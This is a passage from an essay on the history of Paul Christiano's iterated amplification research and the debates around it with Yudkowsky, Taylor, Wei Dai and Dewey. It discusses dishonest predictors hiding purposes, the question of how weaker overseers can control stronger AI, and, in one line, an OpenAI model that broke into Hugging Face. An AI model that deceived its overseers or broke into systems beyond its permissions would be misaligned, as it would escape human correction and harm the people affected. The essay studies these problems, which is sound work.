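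In a later discussion with Nate Soares, Christiano said that language models had made Yudkowsky's position look much worse than it had in 2018. They imitate people loosely, do useful work and make judgments about what one ought to do that mostly match people's, and they don't seem to need superhuman intelligence to do so. Soares wasn't convinced, because he doubted that the hardest kinds of thinking could be split among systems too weak to be dangerous. Christiano seems right that useful imitation has been easier than Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky thought that tests of this sort, such as whether people find a model helpful and sensible, were worthless as a guarantee.

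### Fourteen million days of thought

The dispute over the resources required is the most numerical part of the exchange. In an earlier conversation, Yudkowsky had asked how anyone could get faithful copies out of AI systems they didn't trust. As he understood the answer, people would train a million different predictors of human behaviour, hoping that at least one was honest. They would then find cases where the predictors disagreed, check what a real person did, and discard the predictors that were wrong.

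Yudkowsky estimated how long this would take. Suppose that the simulated bureaucracy sends a quadrillion messages, and that a dishonest predictor can corrupt its output by faking any one of a billion of them. To leave room for the fakes, the predictor has to take a small amount of probability away from the true messages, about one part in a million. Each check against a real person therefore counts against it only very slightly. After N checks, its odds relative to an honest predictor have fallen by a factor of about

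e^(N / 1,000,000).

Seven million checks reduce the odds about a thousandfold. But with a million predictors, some will do well by luck. Yudkowsky allowed another factor of a thousand for this, which brings the total to 14 million checks. Each check takes a day of someone's thought, so this is about 38,000 years of work.

He suspected that the figure applied to each bad predictor separately. If nearly all of the million predictors were bad, the total would be 14 trillion days, enough to occupy eight billion people for almost five years.

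Christiano guessed that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of checks per bad predictor would be enough. If the constant were ten, a million bad predictors would need ten million checks. That total is close to Yudkowsky's figure of 14 million if his figure covers all the predictors together, but about a million times lower if each predictor needs 14 million. Christiano didn't explain how to get by with so few checks. He called this a tricky mathematical problem of a kind that people are good at, and not very scary compared with the others. Yudkowsky added a note to his own text saying that, after five more minutes' thought, he might have found a more efficient method too, though it would work only for perfect copies.

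| | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks per bad predictor | About 14 million | A constant number |
| Slowdown compared with unsafe AI | About 20 times might be acceptable | Even 10 times is "almost totally doomed" |
| Needing a million people | Not realistic for today's governments | Not a dealbreaker |

Christiano's standard for speed was stricter than Yudkowsky's, which fits Christiano's aim of making safe AI that could compete with unsafe AI. Yudkowsky could accept a much slower system because he wanted it for a "pivotal act", a single achievement big enough to change humanity's situation.

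Yudkowsky's calculation had less bearing on Christiano's plans than its several paragraphs suggest. Christiano had mentioned the million predictors as one of three possible techniques, and had since decided, for other reasons, that the idea was probably doomed. He now put more hope in verification, which means proving things about how a system will behave, and in transparency, which means understanding how it works inside.

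### Excited but unconvinced

Christiano called all the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, though not with his account of what Christiano currently believed. He didn't see why Yudkowsky expected them to be about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He thought most of them would trouble MIRI too, because anyone who builds an AI has to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble and make sure the AI does only X. Christiano didn't think decision theory or a theory of logical uncertainty would make this much easier, and he called working on them "procrastinating on the key difficulties".

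Christiano saw one way agent foundations could solve these problems instead of putting them off: building AI without large-scale machine learning. He thought that would be a severe handicap. Even if his own problems were as hard as P versus NP, a famous unsolved question in computer science, he wasn't sure he would rather try to beat Google to AGI without large-scale machine learning. A commenter replied that he overstated how much the alternative would give up, since Soares expected an aligned AGI to combine ordinary machine learning with other things. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that would align an AGI.

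Yudkowsky concluded that Christiano's scheme was "fundamentally just not a way" to get an aligned, powerful AI unless you already have one. He also wrote that he was still excited by Christiano's thinking. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as he said he could use, and wished he could use more.

Christiano had clearly persuaded Yudkowsky that the idea deserved attention, probably before this exchange, since Yudkowsky wrote that he "continued" to be excited. Christiano had partly succeeded in getting him to work on the idea's problems. Yudkowsky didn't offer to pursue the research himself, but he worked through the scheme in detail and listed what would make him "pragmatically interested" in it. Loose copies of good people, and copies of whole groups of such copies, would have to stay good. Together they would have to be capable of a pivotal act, and the goodness of the parts would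 have to actually govern the whole. All this would have to be possible without using too many resources, and before someone else's AI ended the world.

Christiano had not convinced Yudkowsky that the scheme would succeed, and the 2021 chat suggests that he still hadn't by then. Yudkowsky said there that Christiano was trying to have real foundational ideas and that "they're all wrong". But he added that Christiano was one of the few people trying at all, and that with ten more like him something might go right.

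### Ideas and settings

Yudkowsky most valued the idea that trustworthy imitation of people would avoid many of the usual ways for AI to go wrong. He thought it might "prove vital at some point", and he considered any idea that squarely attacks a difficulty in alignment a large and unusual accomplishment, even if it creates new difficulties. Short, informal posts suit such ideas because an author can publish one before knowing whether the rest of a system will fit around it. Yudkowsky didn't praise the format, though, and he might have valued the idea just as much in a formal paper. He was also praising exact imitation, which Christiano considered implausible, so some of his enthusiasm was for a scheme that Christiano wasn't proposing.

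Yudkowsky's main complaint, that too many settings were undecided, counts more directly against the informal style. An author who answers objections one at a time can give sensible answers that conflict with each other. If the simulated people work for a month, there are too few examples to train on, but if they work for a day, they may understand too little. An exact copy may need a dangerous AI, but a loose one may have hidden purposes. A single long treatment would have made these choices harder to avoid. Even ALBA's code used stand-ins for the parts they affect. Some of the confusion came from private conversations, where Yudkowsky had heard about the million predictors, so better posts might not have prevented it.

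Yudkowsky's standards also favour Christiano's habit of identifying unsolved problems. Yudkowsky thought it odd to expect anyone to have a nearly complete plan for aligning AI. A sane researcher, he wrote, would have something like "a map with what you think are the big unsolved areas clearly marked". Christiano had been marking such areas since 2014, and in his replies he named the two problems that would make his approach fail if they proved impossible to solve. Yudkowsky didn't say that this had made him more receptive. Neither gave a probability that the scheme would work, so readers can't tell how far apart "doomed" and not "super pessimistic" were.

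## How the posts became the Iterated Amplification sequence

In the autumn of 2018, readers still had to piece together Christiano's whole programme from blog posts, forum threads and comments. On 29 October he began republishing a selection of the posts as a sequence called "Iterated Amplification" on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research connected to LessWrong. He wanted the sequence to be more structured than his blog and to give readers enough background to follow public discussion of the subject. He described iterated amplification as a research programme rather than a worked-out solution, but he thought it was the most concrete framework anyone had for aligning powerful machine learning.

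The sequence has a preface and 22 posts in five parts, and its schedule ran until February 2019.

| Part | Posts | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem statement | 4 | The problem that iterated amplification is meant to solve |
| Basic intuition | 4 | Approval-directed agents, bootstrapping, HCH, corrigibility |
| The scheme | 5 | Amplification and distillation, described in several ways |
| What needs doing | 4 | Open problems, such as how to choose rewards |
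| Possible approaches | 5 | Partial answers, such as reliability and security amplification |

Christiano added a short note to each part. He thought the intuitions in the second part might matter more than the scheme itself, though they were much less formal. The first four posts of the third part describe variants of the same idea. He advised readers to concentrate on whichever they found clearest and skim the others, apparently because he didn't know which explanation would work.

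People other than Christiano wrote two of those four posts. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", the first post to set out the scheme. Andreas Stuhlmüller wrote "Factored Cognition", about solving problems by breaking them into small pieces. He had founded Ought, a nonprofit that was testing how well people could solve problems this way.

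### What the editing changed

Christiano arranged the posts by topic. The first part goes from *The Steering Problem* (2014) to "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" (April 2018), then back to "Prosaic AI alignment" (2016). The posts in the second part happen to be in the order he wrote them, from December 2014 to June 2017. The third part has the October 2018 experiments before the posts on reliability and security amplification, which are two years older.

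This order suits someone learning the ideas, but it obscures one of Christiano's biggest changes of mind. Security amplification replaced the thoughtful human overseer of the early posts with one who sees only tiny messages. Readers meet Hugh, the early overseer, in the second part and picture him for many posts before reaching security amplification, the second-to-last post. Wei Dai had complained about this during the prize contest. For a while, the contents page also left out the last two posts, including this one, and a reader had to point out that they existed.

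Christiano left the ALBA essay and all of the posts on mimicry out of the sequence. More surprisingly, informed oversight doesn't appear in any of its titles, even though he had called it ALBA's weakest step and one of the two problems that could doom the approach.

Christiano revised the posts he chose only lightly. The 2018 version of "Approval-directed agents" is almost word for word the same as an earlier text on Arbital. It corrects small slips, such as "likley", and adds the two notes in which he took back some of his views on black-box search and learning from examples.

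The notes were old too. In one, Christiano said he hoped to publish his current work in a clear form by the end of 2016, so he must have written it before then. He also stated his main priority there, but the original text below the note still lists three different concerns as his priorities for follow-up research. A newcomer in November 2018 would have found two outdated sets of priorities under a new publication date.

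The sequence made the posts much easier to find and put them in a sensible order. But it was an anthology rather than a single long treatment, which would have required Christiano to settle how his proposals fitted together.

### What "aligned" means

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* was one of the shortest posts and attracted the most discussion. Christiano had published it on his blog in April 2018, and in it he defined an AI A as aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

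Christiano's model was a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help H. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, not realise that H would mind it, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. None of these mistakes makes the assistant less aligned in his sense, because the word describes motives, not knowledge or ability.

Suppose A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers would say that A is trying to do what H wants *de dicto* (A's aim is "whatever H wants") but not *de re* (buying apples isn't what H wants). Christiano meant the *de dicto* sense. An aligned A would also try to decide sensibly whether to ask H about fruit, given how much the choice matters and how annoying the question would be, but it could misjudge that too.

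Christiano admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise". It isn't clear what it means for a machine to try to do something. Knowing what its training rewarded isn't enough, as the example of natural selection and birth control showed. "What H wants" is even harder to pin down. He hoped that a more precise concept lay behind the definition, but thought people might not know whether one did until they had made significant progress.

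Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained in a comment why the definition might be useful. Researchers often split the problem into defining the right behaviour and getting an AI to produce it. Christiano's definition instead suggests splitting it into giving the AI the right motivation and making it competent. A reader later nominated the post for an annual review "primarily for Rohin's comment".

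A commenter who also admired Shah's explanation objected that some urgent problems now fell outside "alignment" and seemed less important as a result, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. The commenter thought a well-meaning AI could still do great harm. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, invent entertainments they couldn't resist, or try to help with philosophy and produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

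Christiano agreed that these were real problems, and that it was bad to use a definition to settle what researchers should work on. He said he shouldn't have written that the excluded problems were much less urgent. But he did think alignment was more urgent, and gave a rough calculation. He put the chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 years at more than a third, and thought misalignment would destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value in those cases. This comes to

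1/3 × 20% ÷ 20 years ≈ 0.3% a year.

Christiano guessed that working on how society's values change might be ten times less cost-effective. His probabilities are easier to find in this comment thread than in most of the posts. They were guesses, but readers could use them to see where they disagreed. For example, someone who thought well-meaning AI would corrupt human values in half of all futures would get a very different answer.

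Part of the dispute was over whose definition of "alignment" to use. Christiano had called his subject "AI control" until 2017, when Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to the term in an email discussion and suggested "alignment". Christiano believed he was following that suggestion. But Arbital's page used "AI alignment" for the whole problem of making advanced AI produce good outcomes, and the commenter thought this older, broader meaning should have priority. Christiano answered that the broad definition might include making an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions lead to better outcomes, in which case it wouldn't separate alignment from capability. He also pointed out that nearly all of MIRI's work fitted his narrower definition. Still, he said he should have updated the post before republishing it.

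A later reviewer doubted that the narrow definition picked out anything definite. Suppose an AI watches a person, infers what they want and pursues it. If its assumptions about human behaviour are poor, it may infer something completely wrong, and it is then unclear whether it is trying to help and making a mistake or trying to do something else. The reviewer also worried about AI that means well but reasons badly about unusual possibilities. For example, it might conclude that it is inside a simulation and take some irreversible step as a result. Shah replied that this was possible but that nobody had shown it was likely, and that an AI with the wrong goals seemed a more likely cause of disaster.

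The first of these points seems hard to answer. We can usually tell whether a human assistant has made a mistake about fruit or secretly dislikes the employer, because we know a lot about what people are like. With a learned system, the only evidence may be that it keeps buying apples. The distinction between motive and competence still helps in deciding what to work on, but a developer can't yet apply it as a test.

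On the podcast AXRP (December 2021), Christiano gave much the same definition as before but called the property "intent alignment", which avoided some of the confusion.

### Five toy tasks

Only one post in the sequence reports experiments. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested whether amplification and distillation could be used to train a neural network. They did the work at OpenAI, which announced it a week before the sequence began.

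Their general idea was to let an expert, H, answer a question Q with help from several copies of the agent in training, X. H breaks Q into smaller questions, copies of X answer them one at a time, and H uses their answers to answer Q. X then learns to give the same answer directly. The training runs four processes at once:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the program records each decision H makes.
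2. A second network, H′, learns from these records to choose sub-questions and combine answers as H would.
3. H′ and X together answer a much larger number of questions.
4. X learns to predict those answers.

H′ saves the expert's time. It only has to learn how to divide up a question, which is much simpler than answering it.

One of the tasks is easiest to picture with a machine that shuffles 64 cards in exactly the same way each time. The network gets a list of where the machine sends the card in each position, and has to work out where a given card will be after, say, 20 shuffles. H knows a trick for this. Ask where the card will be after 10 shuffles, then ask where a card starting from that position will be after 10 more. In symbols, if σ(*x*) is the position to which one shuffle sends a card from position *x*,

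σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)),

and for an odd number of shuffles, H looks up one extra step on the list.

At first X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can work out two or three shuffles from the list alone, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can do two or three, H can use it to do four to seven. Once X has learned those, H can do eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63, without anyone ever showing X a correct answer for 63 shuffles.

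The other tasks were to evaluate a variable defined by a chain of assignments, sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find which of several separate trees a point belongs to. The pattern 0\*\*1\*\*, for instance, has four free places, so it matches 16 inputs. To compute the sum, H fills in the first free place with 0 and then with 1, asks X for the total in each case, and adds the two totals.

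The distance task is stranger because H has no simple way to shorten the problem. To find a good first step from *x* to *y*, H asks X for a suggestion, compares it with another candidate (possibly a random neighbour of *x*), and picks whichever X estimates is closer to *y*. X's suggestions and distance estimates start out useless, and each gradually improves the other.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the network trains on the true answers. They aimed only to come close to supervised learning without those answers, and they succeeded on all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. Amplification needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because the program had to generate its own answers.

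| Task | Times the program consulted H |
| --- | --- |
| Repeated shuffling | 7,000 |
| Chain of assignments | 6,000 |
| Separate trees | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |
| Pattern sums | 10,000 |

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. It would not be feasible for a person to supply that many, but it might be feasible to supply tens of thousands of examples of how to break down a question. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to require many more of these examples, since H′, the model trained to imitate the person, might have to be a high-quality language model.

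The results bear on Yudkowsky's complaint from earlier that year that the rules of Go keep AlphaGo's training on course, while amplification has nothing similar. In these experiments, a network trained on its own assisted answers became steadily more accurate without an outside score. But correct information still entered the training, because the program always answered correctly when H asked for a basic fact, such as where one shuffle sends a card, and H's ways of combining answers were correct by design. The experiments therefore don't address Yudkowsky's worry about what happens when the people at the bottom are wrong or don't understand the problem.

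H was an algorithm that Christiano and colleagues had written for each task, not a person. They acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. They had also picked tasks with known answers so that they could measure success, and sets of questions that already included all the sub-questions X would need to practise. OpenAI called the idea very preliminary in its announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), and said it planned to use real people later.

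As a realistic example, Christiano and colleagues described how someone might compare two designs for a city's transport system. The person could ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, then divide these questions further, down to last-mile costs or the interest rate on the city's debt. The division needn't be efficient, because X can learn from ten copies of itself working together if they do even 10% better than one copy. This makes the requirement much easier to meet, and it is probably the paper's best argument for trying the method on harder problems. But someone would also have to know that the answer was better rather than just more convincing.

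The experiments also show, on a small scale, the growth of errors that had been a problem for ALBA. An assisted answer that depends on two earlier answers is right only if both are. If X correctly answers 99% of questions about 10 shuffles, H, using X's answers, will correctly answer only about 98% of questions about 20. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly in this way at each further level, but the agents still learned these tasks, which go only a few levels deep.

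The work was good evidence that the training loop is stable, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted, but almost no evidence about alignment. Nobody can tell whether an agent that finds the shortest path between two points is trying to help, so there was nothing to oversee. X also didn't have to reason in the steps H used. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because solving a problem as a whole is often more efficient than solving it piece by piece, but it is also a danger for an overseer, since the finished agent may reach its answers in a way that no one approved.

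### Explaining the explanations

Several people wrote guides to Christiano's ideas, which is some of the best evidence of how hard the originals were to understand. Cotra's guide became part of the sequence. A researcher behind recursive reward modelling, a related method from DeepMind, said that Cotra's post and the paper on the five tasks were the clearest accounts of what Christiano was trying to do, but wasn't sure how the paper fitted into Christiano's overall agenda.

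Even Cotra's summary could mislead. It describes distillation as training a fast agent to behave as a person would have. One reader concluded that the first step would need technology close to mind uploading, and asked what use the rest of the scheme would then be.

Alex Zhu wrote the FAQ on Christiano's agenda in 2018, before the sequence began. Zhu had been very confused by the posts and checked points with Christiano many times. Earlier drafts contained serious errors, which Christiano asked Zhu to correct. According to the finished FAQ, most people used "HCH" for the tree of people who can only ask and answer questions, but by then Christiano meant a stronger version, in which the copies can also talk to each other directly and share a memory. When the FAQ was published, Zhu was still confused about exactly how HCH relates to the agents that training would produce.

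At least one reader said the FAQ helped them understand the agenda as a whole for the first time and was a major reason they later came to work on it. This is unusually direct evidence of persuasion, although it was Zhu's explanation that persuaded the reader.

In the summer of 2019, Chi Nguyen, who had no background in machine learning or AI safety, spent about four weeks on another guide. The sequence had been complete for months, but Nguyen thought nothing available was both easy to understand and comprehensive. Christiano reviewed part of the guide, and Nguyen published it in 2020 with Christiano's comments left in.

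Even a careful reader could easily misunderstand Christiano. In the comments, Nguyen wrote that the programme aimed to prevent catastrophic mistakes, and Christiano replied that it was only meant to prevent *intentional* catastrophic actions, the distinction he had written "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" to explain. Nguyen also wrote, based on something Christiano had said in April 2018, that a corrigible AI must be intent-aligned. Christiano answered that he didn't really think this was true, though he might well have said it.

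Difficult ideas often need several explanations, and people don't spend a month explaining something they consider worthless. Besides understanding the ideas, Zhu and Nguyen had to find out which of Christiano's statements he still believed, and the surest way to do that was to ask him.

### What became of amplification

For a few years, amplification was a standard part of discussions of alignment. Many of the proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) use it. The simplest of these adds one safeguard to the basic loop by having the human and the model together inspect the newly trained model from time to time. These mostly remained proposals, and nobody had shown that the inspection would work.

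By 2021, Christiano was moving on from iterated amplification. When a LessWrong reader asked that year whether anyone was still pursuing it, he said he still considered it a plausible way to train superhuman systems but had come to think it had limits. A model may know things that a team of people and weaker models can't work out by breaking questions into parts. The tree of questions also can't be as large as he had once hoped, because its useful size depends on how capable the models are. He had discussed some of these problems before 2018 but hadn't known whether they would require small adjustments or a fundamental change.

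They led him to imitative generalisation, a method in which people and machines first search for written background knowledge that would help a person make good predictions. The AI then learns to answer as a person with that knowledge would. Christiano saw this as closely related to amplification, with similar assumptions and limits. It didn't cover every case either, so he turned to the hardest ones. In 2021 he left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, which worked on getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. This is recognisably the problem of informed oversight, which had no post of its own in the sequence.

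Others developed a more practical method called recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help a person judge an agent's work after seeing the results. The agent can therefore use ideas that nobody would have approved in advance. Christiano thought this allowed more capable agents but added a risk, because a group of weaker systems would have to keep a stronger one in check. He accepted that the method might fail only long after AI had changed the world, but he wanted methods without even hypothetical failures of this kind. He described this as his own choice about how to do research.

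The large demonstration that OpenAI had hoped for never became central to the field. OpenAI researchers who later studied how weak supervisors might control stronger models listed the 2018 paper among work that was theoretical or confined to toy problems. Developers now routinely train a model on output it produced more slowly, by working for longer or making many attempts. This looks like amplification and distillation, but it works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Christiano and his colleagues had designed their method for tasks without such a check.

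Opinion in 2026 is divided on whether the original idea could have gone further. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes called the whole line of research a dead end. He expects agents built this way to be too weak to matter much, either as a danger or as a protection, and compared their importance to that of internet search engines. This is partly because he doesn't think a system can learn by imitation how to keep learning. A commenter replied that the language model GPT-5.4 Pro had recently solved an open mathematical problem, so an argument that such systems can't become very capable may also rule out things they have already done. GPT-5.4 Pro wasn't trained with Christiano's scheme, so the reply doesn't show that amplification would work, but it does make it harder to be confident about what systems that start from imitation can't do.

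Christiano's definition of alignment is in wider use than his training scheme. In the summer of 2026, people were still linking to "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" and arguing about it. One post that linked to it was about how to evaluate the OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another, from July, was titled "A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People".

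## What MIRI-adjacent readers said about the essays

Among people close to MIRI, Jessica Taylor left the fullest record of how Christiano's ideas affected their thinking. Taylor was the first author of MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda and wrote two posts about Christiano's work in 2017. MIRI mentioned the first post in its *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) as an outline of why its researchers and Christiano were pursuing different research. Taylor was probably still working at MIRI then, but had left by July, when the second post, on ALBA, was out.

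### Eighteen intuitions

The earlier post lists 18 intuitions. Christiano and MIRI shared four, six motivated agent foundations, and eight motivated Christiano's approach. Taylor found all 18 at least somewhat compelling.

One of Christiano's intuitions was that nearly every technical problem either has a solution or is hopeless for a reason people can find. For example, no method can guarantee good results when someone trains a model on one kind of data and uses it on a noticeably different kind. Two models can agree on all the training data and disagree everywhere else, and nothing in the data shows which to trust, so researchers can stop looking for such a method. Christiano wanted to treat alignment this way, by proposing an obvious solution, looking for a reason why every solution of that type must fail, and repeating. Taylor thought this was worth doing even if the programme failed,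 because a clearly stated obstruction would show which easier goal to try next. Taylor also thought this approach partly explained why Christiano sounded so optimistic.

Taylor came closest here to praising one of Christiano's three habits, since someone who works this way will naturally publish objections beside proposals. But Taylor was recommending a way of doing research and didn't mention its effect on the writing.

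Taylor was also "somewhat optimistic" about turning existing AI methods into aligned ones, and pessimistic about the alternatives because safety researchers are a small part of the field and so are unlikely to invent better AI than everyone else. If an unaligned system works because gradient descent improves some measure of competence, safety researchers should try to build one that works because gradient descent improves a measure of both competence and alignment. Taylor saw why this might be too ambitious, since MIRI needs to find one good AI design, whereas Christiano needs a method that can make whatever design other people develop aligned.

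The third idea was to aim at people's narrow, short-term preferences. Taylor expected this to avoid some of MIRI's hardest problems, including decision theory and the question of what an AI should do with its goals when it discovers that it was wrong about what the world is made of. A person who wants help with today's work may have no settled decision theory, and an assistant can help without one. By Taylor's account, MIRI's researchers were wary because the idea was vague and making it precise might bring the old problems back.

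Taylor planned to test this by building toy models of agents that have narrow values but no proper utility function. This would have been a change of direction, since agent foundations work usually started from agents that have one. Taylor admitted that the models might turn out "super messy".

Taylor didn't understand how Christiano would deal with questions whose answers nobody can score. Taylor called a task a learning problem if people could score an answer with less than about two weeks' work. An AI can practise on such tasks, but many important questions aren't learning problems. For example, astronomers can't visit a distant galaxy to check their conclusions, yet they reason about it successfully with rules they learned closer to home. Someone could test candidate AIs on small tasks to find one that has such rules, but the one they find might reason well and also have its own goals.

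Taylor thought both sides had come to agree on using agent foundations for this problem, and considered this a lot of progress. MIRI-style theory might produce an algorithm that reasons correctly but far too slowly to use, which something like ALBA might then distil into a fast system. Taylor called this picture vague. Christiano said something similar to Wei Dai a year later, during the prize contest.

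Christiano had persuaded Taylor to work on his ideas, though it's hard to say how much the essays contributed. Taylor referred readers to several of them, but thanked Christiano, Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein for "a lot of conversations on this topic". Taylor also thanked a friend for teaching them how to pick up intuitions from other people, and warned that it usually isn't possible to convey an intuition in text. If that is right, Christiano could not have persuaded Taylor mainly through the essays, however he wrote them.

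### Five months later

Taylor's July post, *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, is more critical. Taylor still thought Christiano was right to attack the whole problem, and expected corrigibility in Christiano's sense to become an important tool. But Taylor called ALBA "seriously incomplete" and no longer knew how to make much theoretical progress on alignment. Taylor ends by suggesting a step back from particular approaches to take a fresh look at the problem, and does not mention the toy models.

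Taylor also questioned the strategy behind Christiano's programme. In Taylor's summary, which Taylor admitted was a caricature, everyone first competes for influence and then uses it for whatever they value. Good people can keep up by copying the methods of bad ones while keeping their own aims. Taylor objected that power corrupts, so people's aims may not survive the competition. Someone who gains resources also gives others a reason to deceive them, and may end up knowing less. And altruists might not have to compete this way, because they ought to be better than others at cooperating.

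Christiano replied that he didn't assume powerful groups couldn't cooperate. He argued that a weak group that expects to do well out of unrestrained competition will refuse to join any agreement unless the others force it to or offer it extremely generous terms. This is a good answer to the point about cooperation, but it doesn't address the one about corruption.

Taylor had reported some of Christiano's views from memory of their last conversation. Christiano mostly agreed with the description but said he might have understated his optimism when they talked, particularly about amplification. Taylor evidently learned much of what Christiano thought from conversation, which could also leave a wrong impression.

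### More pessimistic than either side

Wei Dai commented on both posts, and under the earlier one named two questions on which Christiano and MIRI disagreed. Wei Dai was more pessimistic about both questions than Christiano or MIRI.

One question was how much help people need to work out what they really value. MIRI thought they would need a lot, and that providing it was hard but probably feasible. In 2012, Christiano had imagined people doing this thinking in a safe, simulated environment. Wei Dai thought Christiano now expected them to do it under time pressure while superintelligent AI systems sent them hostile messages. Wei Dai also thought that nobody knew much about how philosophical progress happens, and that without experiments or proofs people's views tend to diverge, as they do in politics and religion. He thought that understanding philosophical progress well enough to build it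 into an AI would probably take decades, even after someone found a promising approach.

The other question was whether aligned AI can compete with unaligned AI. Christiano wanted aligned AI to match unaligned AI, while MIRI, in Wei Dai's view, wanted it to do better. Wei Dai expected both approaches to fall short, because an AI that has to consult a person or work out complicated values has more parts to design, maintain and defend than one that just makes paperclips.

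Taylor suggested a crude plan to find out where the philosophical difficulty lay. An AI would put some people in a secure box with food and housing, gather as much power as it could, and ask them after 100 years what to do next. They wouldn't have to solve philosophy by then, since they could always ask for another century. Taylor asked which part of this plan requires the AI to understand philosophy.

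Wei Dai answered that an AI can defend itself by copying itself or moving to different hardware, but a box of people can't. Worse, he argued, AI systems will have strong reasons to merge, and the AI guarding the box will have to judge which mergers are fair. If it misjudges, its owners could lose most of the future.

Christiano suggested that simple deals might be good enough. Two AI systems, A and B, could jointly build a successor that gathers resources, then flip a coin to decide who controls them. Wei Dai pointed out that this is much worse for a cautious party. Suppose the winner gets 100 units and the loser keeps 1. If A values resources in proportion to their amount, the coin flip is worth

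(100 + 1) / 2 = 50.5 units,

the same as an even split. If B's utility is the logarithm of what it gets, the flip is worth

(log 100 + log 1) / 2 = log 10,

so B would be just as happy with 10 units for certain. If the coin flip is what happens when negotiations fail, A can drive a very hard bargain. Christiano replied that a coin flip was more or less the default anyway, since an actor who doesn't mind risk can keep gambling until it has lost everything or can win a war.

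Mainly, though, Christiano thought that Wei Dai was describing a different problem. In his view, an AI can be harmless in itself and still fail to protect its owner, just as a window can work properly and still let in a sight that drives someone mad. He accepted that bad philosophy might do a lot of damage, but didn't think this could change the value of his own work by more than about a factor of two. He remarked more than once that they were repeating the same arguments. Separating the problems is reasonable for someone deciding what to work on, but less reassuring for anyone who wants to know whether things would turn out well if Christiano succeeded.

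### The toaster

Under the July post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could become confident that a system built by amplification reasons well. Wei Dai saw two ways. Researchers could work out what good reasoning is and show that the system comes close to it, or they could show that it reaches about the same conclusions as a group of people thinking in ideal conditions. Neither looked possible in the time available.

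Christiano thought he only needed the system to become cleverer without anything in it starting to pursue a bad goal. He compared this to using a toaster. He can watch an ordinary engineer design and build it, check that it toasts bread, and then use it. He doesn't need a theory of toaster design or a proof that toast never affects his thinking.

Wei Dai replied that people trust toasters and textbooks because they have a lot of experience with them, and will have nothing comparable for amplification. A textbook with a subtle mistake is also fairly safe today, because no superintelligent rival is looking for readers who have learned the mistake. Christiano's example does show that people can sensibly trust a tool they don't fully understand, but watching the engineer was enough only because the engineer in the example was less capable than Christiano in every respect. Once an AI is cleverer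 than the person watching it, trust depends on informed oversight again.

In July 2017 Wei Dai called Christiano's programme "certainly one of the most promising approaches we currently have" and wished that more people would pay attention to it, but didn't give a reason for the judgment. Wei Dai's comments on Christiano's writing the following year were mostly about how hard it was to understand.

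### Dewey's figures

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, is the clearest case of a reader persuaded by Christiano's writing. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) assessed the core of agent foundations, including decision theory and logical uncertainty. Dewey had talked with MIRI's researchers for five years and read their forum, but reading it isn't quite the same as taking part, so Dewey is better described as a well-informed outsider than as a MIRI-adjacent reader.

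Dewey had spent more than 100 hours with colleagues and advisers trying to write a detailed case for MIRI's work, and they hadn't found one that satisfied them. Dewey settled on a simple version, which is that people who don't understand how an AI should reason will make mistakes in designing it, and even a small mistake may be catastrophic. Dewey agreed with much of this, but doubted that the theory would apply to the first advanced systems. Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that MIRI's programme would significantly help if it matured and hardly anyone did other alignment research.

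Dewey then took other research into account, especially work on training AI to reason as people do or in ways that people approve of. This halved Dewey's estimate of the chance that MIRI's programme would matter, to about 10%. Dewey wrote that these views were "heavily based on Paul Christiano's writing", though they covered a broader group of methods than Christiano's. No other reader put a number on the difference Christiano's ideas made.

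Dewey gave three reasons for optimism about Christiano's approach. First, if people have approved each step of an AI's reasoning, a very harmful decision could only result from a series of approved steps. Second, the AI doesn't have to imitate human judgment perfectly. Dewey quoted Christiano's image of a crater of good-enough behaviour around the right behaviour. Third, the approach suits the AI that people were already building. Dewey called the arguments "pretty loose" and noted that hardly anyone had worked on them, but still thought it likely that something in this area would succeed.

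Soares replied that Dewey had summarised MIRI's case decently, and defended that case with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of the language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. The choice looked minor, but decades later it is still a major source of security holes. Soares thought that early choices in AI design could cause similarly lasting problems, and that theory would help people make them well.

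Wei Dai suspected that Dewey's comparison was unfair. People had discussed MIRI's approach at least ten times as much as Christiano's, so Christiano's might look better only because fewer people had looked for its faults. Some MIRI researchers had apparently studied Christiano's approach but never written down their criticisms. Christiano answered that his work was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, down to actual code. He thought MIRI would meet many of the same problems later and had avoided some objections by being vague. Wei Dai thought this was a fair point but didn't know how to weigh it against his own.

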